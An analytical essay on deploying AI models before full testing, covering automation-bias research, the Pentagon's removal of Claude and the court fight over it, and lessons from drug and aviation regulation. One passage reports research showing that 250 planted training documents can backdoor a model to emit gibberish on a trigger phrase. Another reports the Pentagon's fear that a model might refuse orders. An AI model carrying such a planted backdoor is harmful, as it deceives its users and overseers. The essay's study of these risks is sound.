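People tend to accept automated advice too readily, which psychologists call automation bias. In 1999 Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick had students monitor instruments in a simple flight simulation, some of them with an automated aid that was usually right. When the aid failed to flag an event, students using it noticed the event 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students without an aid. When the aid gave a wrong instruction, students followed it about 65% of the time, even though their instruments contradicted it.

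Experts do better, but not well enough to rely on. In 2023 Thomas Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to grade mammograms using suggestions they were told came from an AI system. The least experienced graded about 80% correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, accuracy fell from 82% to about 46%.

Time pressure makes checking harder. In 2003 US Patriot missile batteries shot down a British and an American aircraft, killing three people. The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, later found that the system was largely automatic and that the military had trained its operators to trust the software.

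None of these cases involved a language model, so the percentages don't carry over directly. But they show that people who check output catch only a share of the mistakes, and that share can be much lower than managers expect. If the dam agency's inspectors caught 59% of mistakes instead of 90%, about four a month would get through instead of one.

Defenders of early deployment can fairly answer some of these objections by pointing out that people also make mistakes without AI, so the comparison should be with the old process, not with perfection. Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone (2024) combined the results of 106 experiments and found that people with AI generally did better than people alone. On average, however, the combination did worse than the better of the two working alone. The losses came in tasks that involved making a decision, while results were better in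 tasks that involved creating something, such as text. This supports early use for drafting much more than for choosing among targets or patients.

Training may also help. Kahn and Michael Horowitz tested 9,000 people in nine countries on identifying aircraft with and without AI advice. People with a little knowledge of AI were the most prone to over-trust it, and the tendency levelled off among those who knew more. An agency could also measure over-trust among its own staff by putting a few known errors in their drafts each month.

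### Critics of commercial models in the military

In *Mind the Gap* (2024), written for the AI Now Institute, Heidy Khlaaf, Sarah Myers West and Meredith Whittaker argued more broadly that commercial models are a poor basis for military work, however carefully officers check them, because developers train them on enormous amounts of text from the open internet. An enemy can plant text there, and the models may also absorb personal information that helps an enemy find people. They wanted armed forces to keep their systems separate from commercial models.

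Later evidence strengthened the point about planted text. In October 2025, Anthropic, UK AISI and the Alan Turing Institute reported that 250 planted documents could make a model produce gibberish whenever it read a chosen phrase. The number needed hardly changed with the size of the model, although the largest model tested was far smaller than a frontier model. No one is publicly known to have done this to a model in government use.

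A practical objection to using only vetted military data is that the resulting model would be much less capable. The Pentagon's own early tools attracted far fewer users than GenAI.mil did. Greater capability is a strong reason to use commercial models for office work, where gibberish would be a nuisance, but a weaker reason to use them for targeting, where an enemy has the most to gain from planting malicious training data.

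### Text that leads to action

A model that only writes text can still do serious harm if someone acts on the text. *Pentagon stops using Anthropic AI tools after blacklisting company, BBC told*, a BBC report republished by MyJoyOnline, describes how officials used Claude with Maven. Unnamed sources said that staff fed it data for tasks such as identifying potential military targets. One source said officials often used the technology to prepare one-page briefs that went up the chain of command. A general who reads such a brief is several steps away from the original reports and has little chance of spotting what the brief left out.

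Kahn's description and the BBC's can both be accurate. A chatbot with no connection to a weapon can still influence where someone aims one.

Organisations also tend to give models more power over time. JPMorgan, for example, began moving from a chatbot to agents within about 15 months. Defenders of deploying first reply that each new power can be approved separately, as White House rules require for high-impact uses. That works only if the agency notices when a use becomes high-impact, which VA did not do with its clinical chat tools.

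### The dispute over Claude

The claim that a buyer can replace a model has had one large test, when the Pentagon removed Claude. The reason was a disagreement over contract terms, not bad answers, but the removal still shows how long a replacement takes.

The terms for US defence and intelligence agencies allowed uses of Claude that Anthropic's commercial policy didn't, including offensive cyber operations. They always ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon selects and kills people by itself. Anthropic couldn't enforce these limits with technology or see what the military asked the model.

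In autumn 2025, during talks about adding Claude to GenAI.mil, the Pentagon told Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop its other restrictions but kept those on surveillance and autonomous warfare. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that existing law was not written for the surveillance AI makes possible, and that Claude might collect more about Americans than its user intended. He also said Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous warfare.

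On 24 February 2026 Hegseth called these concerns "understandable" but gave Anthropic three days to accept the Pentagon's terms. He said that if it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that might sabotage government systems, or might instead use the Defense Production Act to force it to provide Claude without the limits. The second threat treated Claude as essential, which is hard to reconcile with treating it as too dangerous to use.

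Amodei refused on 26 February. The next day Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced the designation about an hour later. A source told Axios that Michael was on the phone offering Anthropic a deal at that moment (*Pentagon blacklists Anthropic, labels AI company "supply chain risk"*, 2026). The source said the deal would have required Anthropic to allow the collection or analysis of Americans' location, web browsing and financial data.

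Hegseth signed the formal designations on 3 March under two laws. The next day, Michael emailed Amodei about a contract, saying "we are very close here".

### Two courts, two answers

Anthropic challenged the designations in two courts, which disagreed about both the law and the government's motives.

| | District court in California | Court of appeals in Washington, D.C. |
|---|---|---|
| Who can pose a risk under the law | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
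| Early ruling | For Anthropic, 26 March | Refused to suspend the ban, 8 April |
| Main ruling | Struck down the designation, 27 August | Upheld the designation 2–1, 25 September |
| Did the government punish Anthropic's speech? | Yes | No |

The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation* covers the early rulings. In the California case, Judge Rita Lin found that the government had no real basis for fearing sabotage and wanted to make an example of Anthropic.

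The D.C. Circuit's majority read the statute before it more broadly. The statute covers anyone who might sabotage "or otherwise manipulate" a product, and the judges held that training Claude to refuse certain tasks was manipulation, whatever the motive, according to the National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*. They also accepted Hegseth's choice to make a "clean break" rather than review Claude's uses one system at a time. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that a supplier would now have to accept the Pentagon's demands or risk being called a security threat, according to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*.

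Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case on 13 October, accusing the majority of turning a law about hostile foreigners into one that reaches every government contractor, according to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*. The government opposed the request on 18 November, according to Foretek's (2026) *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*. Two days later, Morse (2026) predicted that the full court would probably agree to rehear the case, because it had reversed three major pro-executive rulings since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*).

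Both sides made claims about reliability. Anthropic said that Claude might make deadly mistakes if it controlled weapons. The Pentagon feared that Claude might refuse an order, and the appeals court accepted that a "critical defense system" might "fail to engage". Writing for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to Trump, Joel Thayer (2026) similarly argued in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that a supplier that reserves control over lawful military uses creates operational uncertainty.

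Thayer's concern is legitimate, since a model that refuses at the wrong moment isn't trustworthy. But the Pentagon could test for refusals, and Lin noted that the Pentagon had not explained in its record why its existing tests would miss hidden biases. A test could miss a refusal that occurs once in 100,000 requests, but that is true of any supplier's model. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier than other "black box" models. It also dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate the military's version after deployment, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026).

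### Did the removal finish?

Civilian offices stopped using Claude quickly. On the day of Trump's order, GSA suspended Anthropic's models on USAi and the federal personnel office blocked access. The Treasury had removed them by the end of the following week.

The military needed much longer. Hegseth promised a "seamless transition" within six months, a deadline that passed on 27 August. On 17 March Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, said it would take more than a month even to start replacing the Anthropic products used in operations against Iran, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026). On 10 September Michael said the transition was about 90% complete and that he expected to finish it that month.

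The Pentagon probably stopped using Anthropic's products in early October, though no outside body has confirmed this. On 5 October, 220 days after Hegseth's announcement and 39 days after his deadline, the Pentagon told the BBC that it had "ceased the use of Anthropic products". A spokesperson later repeated this in MeriTalk's *DOD Halts Use of Anthropic AI*.

The date is less certain because the BBC's sources said that Claude was part of Maven and was still in use the week before, including in operations against Iran. Michael had said that all the Maven work had moved "months ago". He may have meant only the main system, while some units or contractors kept an older set-up, but neither account gives enough detail to tell.

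Then on 20 November a CNBC interviewer asked Michael whether the Pentagon was using Claude at all. He answered, "Not for sort of war activities, not for our supply chain activities", and not for the things Anthropic refuses to do, according to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). His answer left room for other uses. One may be Mythos, Anthropic's model for finding software flaws. News reports cited in Lin's order said that the National Security Agency, part of the Pentagon, began using it in April, and Michael had called it a separate matter.

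### What the replacement shows

The Pentagon replaced its main classified model during a war without taking Maven out of service, which is evidence for those who defend deploying first and testing in use. The replacement was also faster than some contractors expected. Joe Saunders, whose company RunSafe Security works for the government, had said in a news story carried by WDEZ that certifying a replacement system could take 12 to 18 months.

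But seven months is a long time if the reason for removal is a dangerous fault. The president and the defence secretary had publicly ordered the removal, but the military kept using the model in combat operations while it looked for substitutes. If Claude had been misreading one intelligence report in 50, commanders would have had to choose between using a faulty tool and losing it before they had a substitute. Kahn told the BBC that the delay showed such models "are not just plug and play".

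The difference between the Treasury's week and the military's seven months fits the stages of integration, because a model is harder to remove once people depend on it. The argument that a model can be replaced is therefore a good reason to deploy early in offices, but a weak one for Maven.

The replacements were also new to this work. Analysts had used Claude for years and had some idea of where it went wrong, but much of that knowledge does not transfer to ChatGPT or Grok. Michael's remarks about which models Maven's users liked are useful, but an analyst can prefer a model that makes more mistakes. The public record doesn't show whether Saunders was too pessimistic or the Pentagon shortened its checks.

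For a few months during the changeover, the Pentagon had both the old and the new models, which gave it a rare chance to compare them. It could have given each the same 1,000 reports and had analysts examine every disagreement. That would have missed mistakes the models shared, but it would have found many of the others with little work. Officials haven't said whether they did this.

### Relying on one supplier

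Michael called the Pentagon's reliance on a single model a mistake, mainly because the troops would have been stuck with that model if it had fallen behind its rivals in performance.

Having several suppliers also protects a buyer from a contract dispute, a bankruptcy or a long outage. It protects much less against errors the models share, the same weakness that worries bank supervisors. It also adds to the testing work. If three suppliers each deliver a new version every month, testers have to check 36 versions a year instead of 12.

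A second supplier helps in an emergency only if it is ready. A hospital with a contract for another model would still need weeks to switch if it had never run its notes through that model.

### How medicine and aviation do it

Other fields also let products into use before anyone knows everything about them. A drug company typically tests a new drug on a few dozen people, then a few hundred, then up to about 3,000. A side effect that affects one patient in 10,000 has a 74% chance of not appearing among 3,000 patients, so regulators keep monitoring drugs after approval. Merck withdrew the painkiller Vioxx in 2004, after five years on sale, when a trial showed that it raised the risk of heart attacks and strokes.

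This supports the defenders' claim that some faults appear only in use. But a drug company first has to show in controlled trials that the drug works for a named illness. Few agencies have done anything similar for a chatbot.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) sometimes approves a drug on early evidence if the company promises to complete a further trial. In 2011 it approved Makena, a drug meant to prevent premature births, on those terms. The trial found no benefit in 2019, but the FDA didn't withdraw its approval until 2023. Since late 2022, the law has let the FDA require such a trial to be under way before it approves a drug. A promise to test an AI model after deployment likewise needs a deadline and stated consequences.

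Aviation is a closer model for giving an agent more power. US rules long kept most twin-engine airliners within 60 minutes' flight of an airport, in case an engine failed. In 1985 regulators began to allow 120 minutes for aircraft and engines with a good record, and in 1988 they allowed 180. The standard was no more than about one engine shutdown per 20,000 hours of running for the 120-minute limit, and one per 50,000 for the 180-minute limit. Airlines earned each extension with failure rates measured on real flights that stayed within the earlier, safer limit.

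An important weakness in the comparison is that a developer may replace a model every few months, while a drug's molecule stays the same and an engine changes slowly. The FDA has partly solved this problem for medical software that uses AI. A manufacturer can submit a plan that describes the changes it expects to make and how it will test each one, and then make those changes without a new application. A government buyer could write the same arrangement into a contract.

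General-purpose models also have no single use. Doctors can prescribe a drug for an illness that the regulator never considered, but people constantly use chatbots for unreviewed purposes. Staged approval therefore works best for a defined use, such as summarising discharge letters, and hardly at all for a general-purpose chatbot such as ChatGPT.

### Conditions that would make it defensible

The harm from a fault depends on how many times people use the model before someone removes it. If people use a model *u* times a day, it makes a serious error on a share *f* of those uses, staff need *d* days to notice the fault and *r* more days to remove the model, then the expected number of serious errors is

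*u* × *f* × (*d* + *r*)

Suppose an agency uses a model 10,000 times a day, and the model makes one serious error per 10,000 uses. If the agency notices the problem in a week and switches the model off in a day, it would suffer about eight errors. An agency using the same model that notices after 90 days and needs the Pentagon's 220 days to remove it would suffer about 310.

Each condition for deploying first reduces one of these numbers, or the damage from each error.

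The model should start with few users and no power to act. Suppose an agency tests it on 300 cases and finds no serious errors, which rules out a serious error rate above about 1 in 100. If the agency then allows 100 uses a day and checks every one, it should expect at most about one serious error a day. After 30 days without one, it has 3,000 checked uses, which rule out a rate above about 1 in 1,000, so it can allow 1,000 uses a day at the same risk. This works only if the checkers are careful and the model version stays the same. The agency should require separate evidence before letting the model change records or send messages.

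The agency should log which model and version produced each output, and where the output went. Without records like those that revealed the Medicare breach, *d* could be years.

Staff need an easy way to report a model's bad answers without fear of punishment. NASA has run a confidential system since 1976 that lets pilots and controllers report their own mistakes and near misses. It receives roughly 100,000 reports a year. The aviation regulator usually doesn't penalise people for accidental violations that they report promptly. A doctor who signed an AI-written note containing an invented allergy might well report it if given the same protection.

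The agency should test rollback by turning the model off for a day, with little warning, and seeing whether the work continues. If the work can't continue, the agency depends on the model and should no longer treat the deployment as a trial. An office could run this drill with little disruption, and one held before February 2026 could have shown the Pentagon how hard Claude would be to remove. Maven would need a more careful version, perhaps during an exercise rather than a war, with analysts producing the same briefs by hand or with a second model that has already passed its tests.
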